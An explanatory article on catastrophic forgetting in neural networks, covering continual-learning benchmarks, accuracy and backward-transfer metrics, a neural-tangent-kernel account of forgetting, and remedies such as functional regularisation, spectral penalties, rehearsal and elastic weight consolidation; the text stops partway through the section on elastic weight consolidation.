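# Catastrophic forgetting and functional regularisation: what is lost when only a subset of past data is kept

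## The problem: learning tasks in sequence without the old data

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on a later one. For example, a network that has learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and then trains only on twos and threes, may soon do badly on zeros and ones. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. It trains one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier ones. Functional regularisation is a family of continual learning methods that penalise changes in the network's outputs during training, however its weights change. Computing the penalty exactly would require every old input, so most methods compute it only on a small stored subset.

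### Networks, losses and training steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$. For a classifier, this output is a list of scores, one per class. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The loss measures how badly the network does. In classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples.

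The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on the full dataset at every step would be slow, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. The shortcut works because the batch gradients agree on average with the full one, and they agree only if the batches come from all of the data. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, point out that deep learning owes its best results to exactly this condition. Once old classes stop appearing, the condition fails. Each step then lowers the loss on the current data, and nothing in the calculation registers its effect on the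 old.

To say how far a classifier has drifted, one needs a measure of difference between two sets of class probabilities. The common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old network gave the probabilities $p_k$ and the new one gives $q_k$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the old network was 90% sure that an image showed a zero and 10% that it showed a one. If the new network says 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23; if it says 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. In the first case the answer is still right, and a count of errors would have missed the change altogether.

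### The setting, and why the old data may be gone

Datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_T$ arrive in turn, one per task. While the network learns task $t$ it has free access to $D_t$, to the weights $w_{t-1}$ with which it finished the previous task, and perhaps to a small memory of earlier material. Let $L_t(w)$ be the loss on task $t$. The aim is to find weights that make the total small:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(w).$$

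Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, state the goal in this form and add that the learner can evaluate only the current term of the sum at any moment, which makes the problem hard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, write the same objective with expected losses, since the aim is to perform well on new examples from every task.

Joint training, or training on the data of all tasks at once, minimises the whole sum directly and is the usual upper reference for continual learning. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a network that forgets its first task while learning a second can often learn both if the examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

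One alternative is to keep all the data and train on it jointly, and many companies do something close to this. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners periodically retrain the entire network from scratch on old and new data together. They accept the large amount of computation this takes because training on the new data alone does not work, and even continued training on the mixture often disappoints. Storage also grows with every task. Sometimes joint training is impossible because the old data cannot be kept or accessed. Pan and colleagues mention privacy rules that forbid keeping past examples, and robots that meet new tasks after the data from old ones has become unavailable.

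Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied real maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations enter production while earlier ones remain in operation, so a model that predicts maintenance needs has to learn the new configurations without getting worse at the earlier ones. Industrial machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up when conditions turn out badly. The baselines included fine-tuning (plain further training on the new data), methods that adapt a model from one kind of data to another, online learning methods, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning gave better predictions and reduced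 cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines, though this figure alone does not show how close the methods come to joint training on all five years of data.

### Three versions of the same digit problem

Most experiments in the field use far smaller problems. The most common source is MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each, for instance 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) showed that Split MNIST is three different benchmarks, depending on what the network has to predict at test time.

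In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task number along with the image. For an image from the first pair of digits in Split MNIST, it only has to choose between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers are the same for every task, and the network is not given the task number. It might have to classify each digit as even or odd, for example. Feuerriegel treats the Bosch problem as domain-incremental. In class-incremental learning, the network must pick the right digit out of all ten, although it never saw more than two of them in the same task.

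The difference is built into the last layer of the network. In task-incremental learning, researchers usually give each task its own output units, called a head, and compute the softmax over those units alone. The network then cannot classify a 1 as a 2, because the softmax excludes the unit for 2. The other two versions use one head for all tasks, with two units in the even-or-odd problem and ten when each digit has its own unit. Older papers often call these arrangements "multi-headed" and "single-headed".

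Van de Ven and colleagues ran all three versions with the same basic network, which had two hidden layers of 400 units each, and repeated every experiment 20 times. The table gives the average test accuracy (%) over the five tasks for training in sequence with no protection, for elastic weight consolidation (which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks), and for joint training.

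| Split MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

On Split MNIST, the weight penalty appears to prevent almost all forgetting when each task has a separate head, but almost none when all ten digits share one. In the shared-head version the network scores about 20%, which is what it would get by recognising only the last two digits it learned. A Split MNIST result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

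Even the 99.1% is somewhat suspect. When the task number is available, the weights can be divided among five small networks, one per task, which prevents forgetting entirely. This scored 99.6%, above elastic weight consolidation and most of the other methods in the comparison. Class-incremental learning is also hard because the network has to tell a 1 from a 2, although no single task contained both. Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesise that this is why penalties fail there when used alone, since a network that keeps the old distinction between 0 and 1 while learning the one between 2 and 3 does not thereby learn to tell 1 from 2.

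Two other benchmarks are common. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels, with one fixed shuffle per task. Split CIFAR divides the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 among tasks, as Split MNIST does with the digits. These datasets contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) uses an early form of the permuted problem to represent tasks that share a structure but differ in format, as Italian and Spanish do. Models trained on the permuted problem normally use one output head for all tasks. By 2022, researchers had largely abandoned it as too artificial, according to van de Ven and colleagues. Papers split CIFAR in different ways. Van de Ven and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, on which joint training reached only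 78.8% with separate heads and 49.8% with a shared one. One method that rehearses generated data scored 79.1% with separate heads, so joint training is a reference point, not a strict upper limit.

### Measuring what was kept

The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task one tests the network on every task and writes the results into a square table $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

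$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}.$$

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the network had learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

A large negative value means forgetting. A positive value means that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones, which happens but is hard to achieve.

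Here are invented figures for two tasks, each a choice between two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. One network trains freely on the second task, and the other trains on it under a heavy penalty on any change.

| Accuracy (%) | Free: task 1 | Free: task 2 | Restrained: task 1 | Restrained: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 98 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| After task 2 | 62 | 96 | 97 | 61 |

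The free network has an average accuracy of (62 + 96)/2 = 79 and a backward transfer of 62 − 98 = −36. The restrained network has the same average, (97 + 61)/2 = 79, but a backward transfer of 97 − 98 = −1. The average doesn't show that the free network forgot much of the first task while the restrained network barely learned the second. Backward transfer alone would also mislead, because it makes the restrained network look nearly perfect. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) gives the same warning about any method that holds back learning on the current task.

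This happens in real experiments too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks made by rotating the MNIST digits through different angles. With one pass over each task's data and no protection against forgetting, the network ended at an average accuracy of 53%, with a backward transfer of −8 points. The loss was small, but the network had also learned the tasks poorly. The two numbers imply that it had reached only about 61% on a typical task just after training on it, while the same network trained on all the tasks shuffled together got 83%. With five passes per task, it reached roughly 81% on each task but then lost about half of that, ending at an average of 43% with a backward transfer of −40 points. Longer training therefore lowered the sequential network's final accuracy, whereas five passes over the shuffled data raised accuracy to 89%.

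### The penalty one would like to have

If the old data is missing, the obvious thing to preserve is what the network learned from it. One could hold the weights near their earlier values, but, as Pan and colleagues argue, the weights matter only through the outputs they produce, and the relation between the two is complicated. Swap two hidden units together with all their connections and the weights change while every output stays the same. In other places a modest change in the weights can alter many predictions. It seems better to penalise changes in the outputs themselves. In its simplest form, which Pan and colleagues give as their starting point, the network learns task $t$ by minimising

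$$L_t(w) \;+\; \delta \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \, \sum_{x \in D_s} \left\| f_w(x) - f_{w_{t-1}}(x) \right\|^2 .$$

The first term is the loss on the new task. The second sums, over every input of every earlier task, the squared difference between the network's current output and its output before the new task began. The number $\delta$ sets the weight of this second term. For a classifier, one can use the KL divergence instead of the squared difference. Up to a constant factor, the double sum is the function-space distance between the old and new networks, which is the average difference between their outputs, here over the past inputs.

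The penalty needs no old labels, because a saved copy of the earlier weights supplies the outputs to match. But the network must process all the old inputs repeatedly as its weights change. Anyone who could do that and had also kept the labels could train on all the tasks jointly, without the penalty. Because the full penalty requires all the old inputs, Pan and colleagues call it infeasible, and methods usually sum over a small stored subset of each $D_s$ instead.

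In the Split MNIST experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, methods with a memory could store 100 images per digit. When such a method reaches the last pair of digits, it has 800 stored images to represent about 48,000 earlier ones. The penalty directly constrains the network's outputs only on those 800. Outputs on the other 47,200 or so are preserved only to the extent that constraining the stored images also preserves them.

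## Why a new task overwrites an old one: the experiments of 1989 and the theory since

Training a network on one input also changes its outputs on others. This causes catastrophic forgetting, because each step on the new task also shifts the outputs on the old one. Whether a penalty on 800 stored images also protects the other 47,200 depends on the same effect. Psychologists first measured the forgetting in 1989 and 1990 and traced it to the weights that old and new knowledge share. Work since 2020 has turned this explanation into a formula. For some simple networks, it predicts exactly how training on the new task will change the outputs on the old one.

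### Sums and word lists

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a network single-digit addition. They first trained it on the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the twos. After ten trials the figure was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of the ones right. The new training at first badly disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were on both lists.

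People forget too, but more gradually. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. According to *APECS*, a paper on associative memory, people who had almost mastered the second list could still recall about half of the first. On a version of the same task, McCloskey and Cohen's network recalled almost nothing of the first list. It had no trouble learning both lists together, so the forgetting came from training on one after the other. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, longer training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

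Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks to reproduce each input pattern at their output, so that a good copy can indicate that the pattern is familiar. When trained on items one after another, the networks rapidly forgot even those they had learned well. They also got worse, or got better and then worse, at telling studied items from new ones as training went on. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with previously learned memories and one with added context, but none solved the two problems.

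These early studies used strict scoring. As French explains, an old answer counted as lost unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases in which they could not.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

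Researchers at the time saw catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A memory system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable because each answer has its own entry, but it has no answer for an input it has not stored. A neural network computes all its answers from the same weights. Sharing weights lets it generalise to new inputs and handle damaged ones, but according to French it is also the root cause of the forgetting.

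French attributed forgetting more specifically to overlap in the hidden layer. If old and new inputs activate many of the same hidden units, changing those units' connections to learn the new inputs also changes the network's answers to the old ones. He tested this idea with an algorithm that sharpened the hidden activity, raising the most active units a little and lowering the rest, so that different inputs overlapped less. Forgetting fell considerably, as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But networks with such sparse activity generalise less well and are worse at telling inputs apart, so sharpening also weakens the abilities that make shared weights useful.

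Some evidence suggested that overlap between old and new inputs need not be harmful. McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on a random sample from a highly structured domain, and later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. The usual explanation is that the networks had already learned the domain's regularities from the sample, so new examples required few changes. An account of forgetting therefore needs to consider both how much the network still has to learn and how far old and new inputs overlap.

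### The Jacobian and the neural tangent kernel

The modern theory uses derivatives to measure overlap. The Jacobian $J$ of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the outputs change by about $J\delta$.

Suppose a network has a single output and takes one training step on a new example $b$ with target $y_b$. With the loss $\tfrac12 (f(b)-y_b)^2$, the gradient is the error $f(b)-y_b$ times the row $J_b$, so the step is

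$$\delta = -\eta\,\bigl(f(b)-y_b\bigr)\,J_b^\top .$$

The output on an old input $a$ then changes by about

$$J_a\,\delta = -\eta\,\bigl(f(b)-y_b\bigr)\,J_a J_b^\top .$$

The quantity $J_a J_b^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for another. A small step on $b$ leaves the output on $a$ unchanged if the kernel is zero. If the kernel is large and positive, a step that lowers the output on $b$ also lowers the output on $a$, even when that makes the prediction for $a$ worse.

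For whole tasks the same products form matrices. With $J_A$ as the Jacobian on the old inputs and $J_B$ as the Jacobian on the new ones,

$$K_{AA}=J_AJ_A^\top,\qquad K_{BB}=J_BJ_B^\top,\qquad K_{AB}=J_AJ_B^\top .$$

The last matrix links every output on the old task to every output on the new one. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a paper on removing facts from a trained model, explains that the one-step rule holds throughout a run of small steps if one recomputes the kernel at the current weights each time. A formula for the whole run must also assume that the Jacobians stay as they were at the start.

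### The change in the old outputs, step by step

Suppose the network has finished task A with weights $w_A$ and now trains on task B, whose targets are $y_B$. Write $f_A(w)$ and $f_B(w)$ for its outputs on the inputs of the two tasks. The derivation in Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, starts from the loss

$$\tfrac12\,\|f_B(w)-y_B\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_A\|^2 .$$

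The second term is an optional penalty on moving the weights, and setting $\lambda=0$ removes it. Let $\delta=w-w_A$ be the weight change, and let $r_B=f_B(w_A)-y_B$ be the residual, meaning the errors on task B before any training on it. The first step is to linearise, which means to treat the outputs as straight-line functions of the weights:

$$f_B(w_A+\delta)\approx f_B(w_A)+J_B\,\delta .$$

The loss is then $\tfrac12\|J_B\delta+r_B\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, a quadratic function of $\delta$. Its gradient is zero at the minimum, so

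$$(J_B^\top J_B+\lambda I)\,\delta=-J_B^\top r_B .$$

The matrix on the left has a row for every weight in the network, possibly millions. A smaller matrix will do. Both $(J_B^\top J_B+\lambda I)J_B^\top$ and $J_B^\top(J_BJ_B^\top+\lambda I)$ multiply out to $J_B^\top J_BJ_B^\top+\lambda J_B^\top$, so they are equal, and this makes it possible to rewrite the solution as

$$\delta=-J_B^\top\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B .$$

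Now the matrix to invert has only one row per output on task B. Multiplying the weight change by $J_A$ gives the change in the old outputs:

$$\Delta f_A\approx-K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B .$$

The residual is the part of task B's targets that the network does not yet predict. The inverse turns this residual into a coefficient for each new example, accounting for the new examples' effects on one another, and $K_{AB}$ converts these coefficients into changes in the predictions on the old inputs. If $\lambda=0$ and $K_{BB}$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces it and gives the smallest weight change among those that fit task B best.

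The formula can be evaluated before the first step on task B if the old inputs are available. $K_{AB}$ requires the Jacobian on those inputs, but not their labels. For discarded examples, the formula still describes the damage but can't be evaluated.

### A network with two weights

In a small example, a model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. The old input A has features (1, 1) and the new input B has features (1, 0). After learning A, the weights are (1, 1), so the model correctly predicts 2 for A and predicts 1 for B. The target for B is 0, so the residual is 1.

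The model is linear, so its Jacobian on each input is the list of that input's features. Therefore $K_{AB}=1\cdot1+1\cdot0=1$ and $K_{BB}=1$. With $\lambda=0$, the formula gives a change of $-1\cdot1\cdot1=-1$ at A. Training on B alone moves the weights to (0, 1), so the prediction for A falls from 2 to $0+1=1$, matching the formula.

The weights (0, 2) would have been right for both inputs, so the model has room for both tasks. It still forgets one of them because training on B never reaches those weights. B's second feature is zero, so no step on B can change the second weight.

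A penalty on moving the weights preserves A only by limiting how much the model learns of B. With $\lambda=1$, training ends at the weights (0.5, 1). The prediction for A falls only to 1.5, but the prediction for B gets only halfway to its target. With a larger $\lambda$, the model retains more of A and learns less of B. A penalty on changes in the *output* at A allows any movement that keeps the sum of the two weights at 2, so the model can raise the second weight while it lowers the first, and it reaches (0, 2). This small example illustrates the case for functional regularisation, although it helps that the only old input was still available.

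### Overlap between tasks

The formula predates Hidekel and Raviv's paper. Doan, Bennani and colleagues use the same kernel expression in a proof in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020), and credit it to another 2020 paper, by Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama. Hidekel and Raviv acknowledge this and present their contribution as an analysis of which outputs change.

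Doan and colleagues were after the total amount of forgetting, which they define as the sum of the squared changes in the outputs on old test inputs. Each task's Jacobian picks out a set of directions in weight space, the ones in which moving the weights affects that task. Their overlap matrix compares the old task's directions with the new task's. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets, equal to 1 for a direction they share and 0 for perpendicular ones. For one later task, they show that

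$$\|\Delta f_A\|^2\le\sigma_1^2\,\cos^2\theta_1\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the old task's Jacobian, $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between the two sets and $\delta$ is the weight change. In the two-weight example the angle is 45 degrees and the bound is $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=1$, exactly the squared change at A. Doan and colleagues extend the bound to several later tasks by adding one term per task. That step is not safe in general, because two equal changes in the same direction produce four times the squared change of one, not twice.

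Overlap between tasks creates a risk of forgetting but does not guarantee it. Two identical tasks overlap completely, but the second leaves no residual to fit, so training on it changes nothing. Later tasks can also undo a change that an earlier one made.

The analysis suggests that keeping training steps perpendicular to the directions the old task uses would reduce forgetting. Orthogonal gradient descent does this by storing output gradients for some old examples and removing the part of each new step that lies along them. In the two-weight example, removing the part along (1, 1) leaves a step that lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, which again leads to (0, 2). Doan and colleagues instead took the gradients of a larger sample and stored only their principal components, the few directions along which the gradients vary most.

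On Rotated MNIST, plain training lost 29.6 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, orthogonal gradient descent lost 16.5, and the version with principal components lost 11.7. Forgetting between the first and fifteenth tasks was lower when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix was smaller, as the theory predicts. The version with principal components matched the original while storing 100 directions instead of 200. On Permuted MNIST, where the tasks share little structure that a few components could capture, the two versions performed about equally.

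### Predicted and actual change

Hidekel and Raviv tested the formula. They computed the predicted change in the old outputs, trained on the new task, and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual change, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.99 on Split MNIST with a small fully connected network and on Split CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network.

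Hidekel and Raviv also took large networks pretrained on images, froze everything except a new final layer, and trained that layer on Split CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the similarity was about 0.994. With two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, it was within a few hundred-thousandths of 1. They attribute the ResNet's larger gap to training that had not fully converged.

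The near-perfect figures are weak evidence about deep networks in general. When only the final layer trains, the model is linear in its trainable weights, so the formula has to hold if training converges, and the test mainly confirms that the calculation was right. The results for the two small networks trained from scratch are more informative. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so a prediction ten times too large would still score 1. Hidekel and Raviv report a separate test of size across ten pairs of Split MNIST tasks. Ranking the pairs by the overall magnitude of $K_{AB}$ matched their ranking by actual forgetting fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.88. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.36 and could have been due to chance.

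### A few patterns carry most of the loss

Any change in the old outputs is a sum of independent patterns, which are the eigenvectors of $K_{AA}$. Each pattern has one number for every old output, and a large eigenvalue means that a small change in the weights can produce a large change in that pattern. On Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv found that one to six patterns accounted for between 50% and 90% of the forgetting, measured by the squared change in the old outputs.

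In most networks, a few eigenvalues of the kernel are much larger than the rest, so almost any change might look concentrated. To test whether this explains the result, Hidekel and Raviv kept the same kernel matrices but replaced the real residual with a random one of equal size. The table gives how many of the 500 possible patterns on Split MNIST were needed to account for 50% and 90% of the squared change.

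| Change in the old outputs | Patterns for 50% | Patterns for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual forgetting | 1 | 4 |
| Random residual, same kernel | 52 | 217 |

A single pattern accounted for 78% of the actual forgetting. The kernel alone therefore does not explain the concentration, which also depends on how the new task requires the outputs to change. With a shared head, the required change seems to be much the same for every input, with higher scores for the new classes and lower scores for the old. Another of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. Without protection, it assigned every old test image to one of the new digits. With elastic weight consolidation, it still did so for 98.7% of them, but it could usually tell the old digits apart, getting 84.4% right when it had to choose among only those.

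### The spectral penalty and its rivals

If a few patterns carry most of the damage, it may be enough to protect those. After each task, Hidekel and Raviv's spectral penalty stores some of the task's inputs, called probes, along with the network's outputs on them and the $k$ leading eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of the kernel on those probes. While the network learns later tasks, it pays

$$\frac{\mu}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(u_j^\top\bigl[f_A(w)-f_A(w_A)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

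for each earlier task, where $\mu$ sets the strength. The bracket is the change in the stored outputs, and the penalty counts only the part of it that lies along the chosen patterns. Other changes cost nothing.

The next table compares this with other methods on five tasks with one shared head. Replay means training again on stored examples with their labels. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* introduced DER++, which adds to replay by also training the network to match its own earlier outputs on the stored examples. Distillation trains the network to match its earlier outputs without using the old labels. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

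| Method | Split MNIST: accuracy (%) | Split MNIST: forgetting | Split CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-10: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7 | 99.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 19.8 | 99.5 | 18.7 | 88.7 |
| Replay | 56.7 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 82.7 |
| DER++ | 65.9 | 42.0 | 28.4 | 78.6 |
| Distillation ("LwF") | 80.3 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

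The "LwF" in the table's distillation row stands for Learning without Forgetting, a method that in its original form keeps no old data and matches the old network's outputs on the *new* task's inputs. Hidekel and Raviv's version uses stored probes from the old tasks, as their own results show. Its accuracy on Split MNIST rises from 67.1% with 20 probes to 92.4% with 200, and the table's 80.3% is the figure for 50. This version is a subset-based method that penalises every change in the stored outputs, so its score is not evidence that distillation works without a memory.

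The spectral penalty leads to the least forgetting on both datasets, but the network also seems to learn less. Adding the forgetting on the four earlier tasks back to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after training on each task. On Split MNIST this average is about 87% for the spectral penalty and 99% for distillation, and on Split CIFAR-10 it is about 73% and 91%. So part of the reduction in forgetting comes from learning the new tasks less well. On Split CIFAR-10 this trade-off slightly improved final accuracy, but 32% is still poor for ten classes.

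Accuracy also depends on $k$. On Split MNIST, it was 43.2% with one protected pattern, 72.7% with five and 84.6% with fifty. Protecting one pattern is therefore not enough across five tasks, even though one pattern may account for most of the loss between two. With $k=50$, the spectral penalty was about four points more accurate than full distillation when there were 50 probes per task, but four points less accurate when there were 200. Hidekel and Raviv suggest that concentrating the penalty helps when there are few probes, while a larger set can constrain all the outputs well.

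Elastic weight consolidation failed even though, as Hidekel and Raviv found, the weights it protected most were almost exactly those with the most influence on the vulnerable patterns. It penalises each weight separately, so it reduces all weight changes and cannot single out the combinations that leave the old outputs unchanged. In their test, it roughly halved the change both inside and outside the vulnerable patterns. When each task had its own head, elastic weight consolidation recovered to 88.4% on Split CIFAR-10, ahead of the spectral penalty's 86.3%.

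### Where the formula is exact and where it is local

The formula is exact when the outputs are linear in the trainable weights, the loss is the squared error and training reaches the minimum loss. A frozen network with a trainable linear final layer satisfies the first condition. In that case, $K_{AA}$ consists of one copy of $G$ for each class, where $G$ is the matrix of inner products between the frozen features of the old inputs. Each eigenvalue of $G$ therefore appears once per class in $K_{AA}$, so the number of patterns worth protecting should grow with the number of classes.

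Hidekel and Raviv tested this on Split CIFAR-100 with a frozen ResNet-18. With 100 patterns, the spectral penalty reached 39.9% and distillation on all the stored outputs 39.8%. With so many classes, the broad penalty already falls mostly on the vulnerable patterns, which would explain the similar results.

Elsewhere the formula is only a local approximation around $w_A$. If the whole network trains, its internal features change, and so do the Jacobians. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) lists feature learning and the randomness of training among the reasons why networks of ordinary width depart from the kernel's predictions. In the experiments of Doan and colleagues, the kernel stabilised after the first task on Split CIFAR but kept changing steadily on the MNIST benchmarks. Hidekel and Raviv found that the vulnerable patterns on Split MNIST had rotated by 26 degrees on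 average after four more tasks, and individual patterns by as much as 83 degrees. A penalty built on the original patterns then partly protects the wrong ones. Classifiers also normally train with the softmax loss rather than the squared error, and Hidekel and Raviv leave that case open.

### Forgetting as collapse

Another explanation looks at what happens to the features themselves. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, argue that networks forget because their internal representations collapse into a few dimensions, which forces new tasks to overwrite the old. They measure this by effective rank. One divides the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix by their sum to get proportions $p_i$, and computes

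$$\mathrm{eRank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four is much larger than the others, the effective rank is close to 1.

Zhu and Jin trained two networks on Split MNIST with a separate output head for each task, and two on Split CIFAR-100 with a shared head. They trained each network without protection against forgetting, with replay from a buffer of up to 2,000 examples, and with the original form of Learning without Forgetting, which uses the new task's inputs. In the unprotected fully connected network, the effective rank of the last hidden layer's activity fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. With replay, the effective rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing.

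This is a correlation, and other results in the same paper fit it less well. A recurrent network on Split MNIST had a low effective rank under every method, yet replay almost eliminated its forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, Learning without Forgetting left the early layers of a ResNet-18 with a lower effective rank than plain training did, but its final accuracy was near 60%, compared with about 20% for plain training. No experiment changed the rank while holding everything else fixed, so collapse could be a cause of forgetting, a consequence of it or a side effect of the same training.

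Forgetting also doesn't require the features to collapse. The two-weight model forgets although its features never change. In Hidekel and Raviv's frozen ResNet-18, the features could not collapse either, yet elastic weight consolidation scored only 9.9% on ten tasks, about what a network would score if it could do only the last task.

Researchers also disagree about how much the features lose. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) describes an early finding that representations hardly deteriorate even without protection, which would mean that most of the forgetting happens in the final layer. A later study trained simple classifiers on the features before and after a new task and found a real loss. The same paper cites evidence that the rank of the features within each class rises with each task when the network is distilled from an earlier copy of itself. Falling rank is therefore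 not a general feature of learning in sequence, though rank could still collapse under unprotected training.

The two explanations may partly describe the same process, though none of these experiments tested whether they do. If the features of old and new inputs collapse into the same few dimensions, their Jacobians in the final layer become more alike, the entries of $K_{AB}$ grow relative to the rest of the kernel, and a step on the new task disturbs the old outputs more. The kernel formula would then describe the damage from one task to the next, and collapse would help to explain why that damage gets worse over a long sequence of tasks.

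## Early remedies, 1995 to 2020: rehearsal, weight penalties and distillation

The kernel formula predicts the damage to old outputs only if the old inputs are still available, and a continual learner usually has few or none of them. The remedies of 1995 to 2020 each use a substitute for the full set of old inputs. Some check the old function on random inputs, on the new task's inputs or on a small store of old examples. Others keep an importance score for each weight and no inputs. This choice largely determines which outputs a method protects.

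### Random inputs labelled by the old network

The simplest remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the training on new ones. Anthony Robins (1995), in *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*, studied rehearsal and then considered what to do if no old examples survive. He proposed making up inputs. Before the new training starts, one feeds random patterns into the network and records its outputs. These pairs of patterns and outputs then join the training data for the new task. In the notation of the previous section, with random inputs $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the network minimises

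$$L_B(w)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|f_w(r_j)-f_{w_A}(r_j)\|^2 .$$

The second term is an early form of functional regularisation. It needs neither the old inputs nor their labels, only the old network.

The weakness is that random inputs may differ from the old data, so preserving the model's outputs on them need not preserve its old predictions. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the old input A had features (1, 1), the new input B had features (1, 0) with target 0, and the weights started at (1, 1). Suppose the only random input is (2, 1), on which the old model gives 3. The weights (0, 3) fit B and keep that output at 3, so the penalty is zero, but the prediction for A rises from 2 to 3. With a second random input in another direction, the recorded outputs would determine both weights, and the model could not learn B without changing at least one of those outputs.

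Placement is harder with images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and setting them at random produces an image that looks like static. Keeping the outputs constant on such random images protects the outputs on digits only to the extent that the kernel links the two kinds of image.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no inputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to tying each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. After task A, the network learns task B by minimising

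$$L_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_{A,i})^2 .$$

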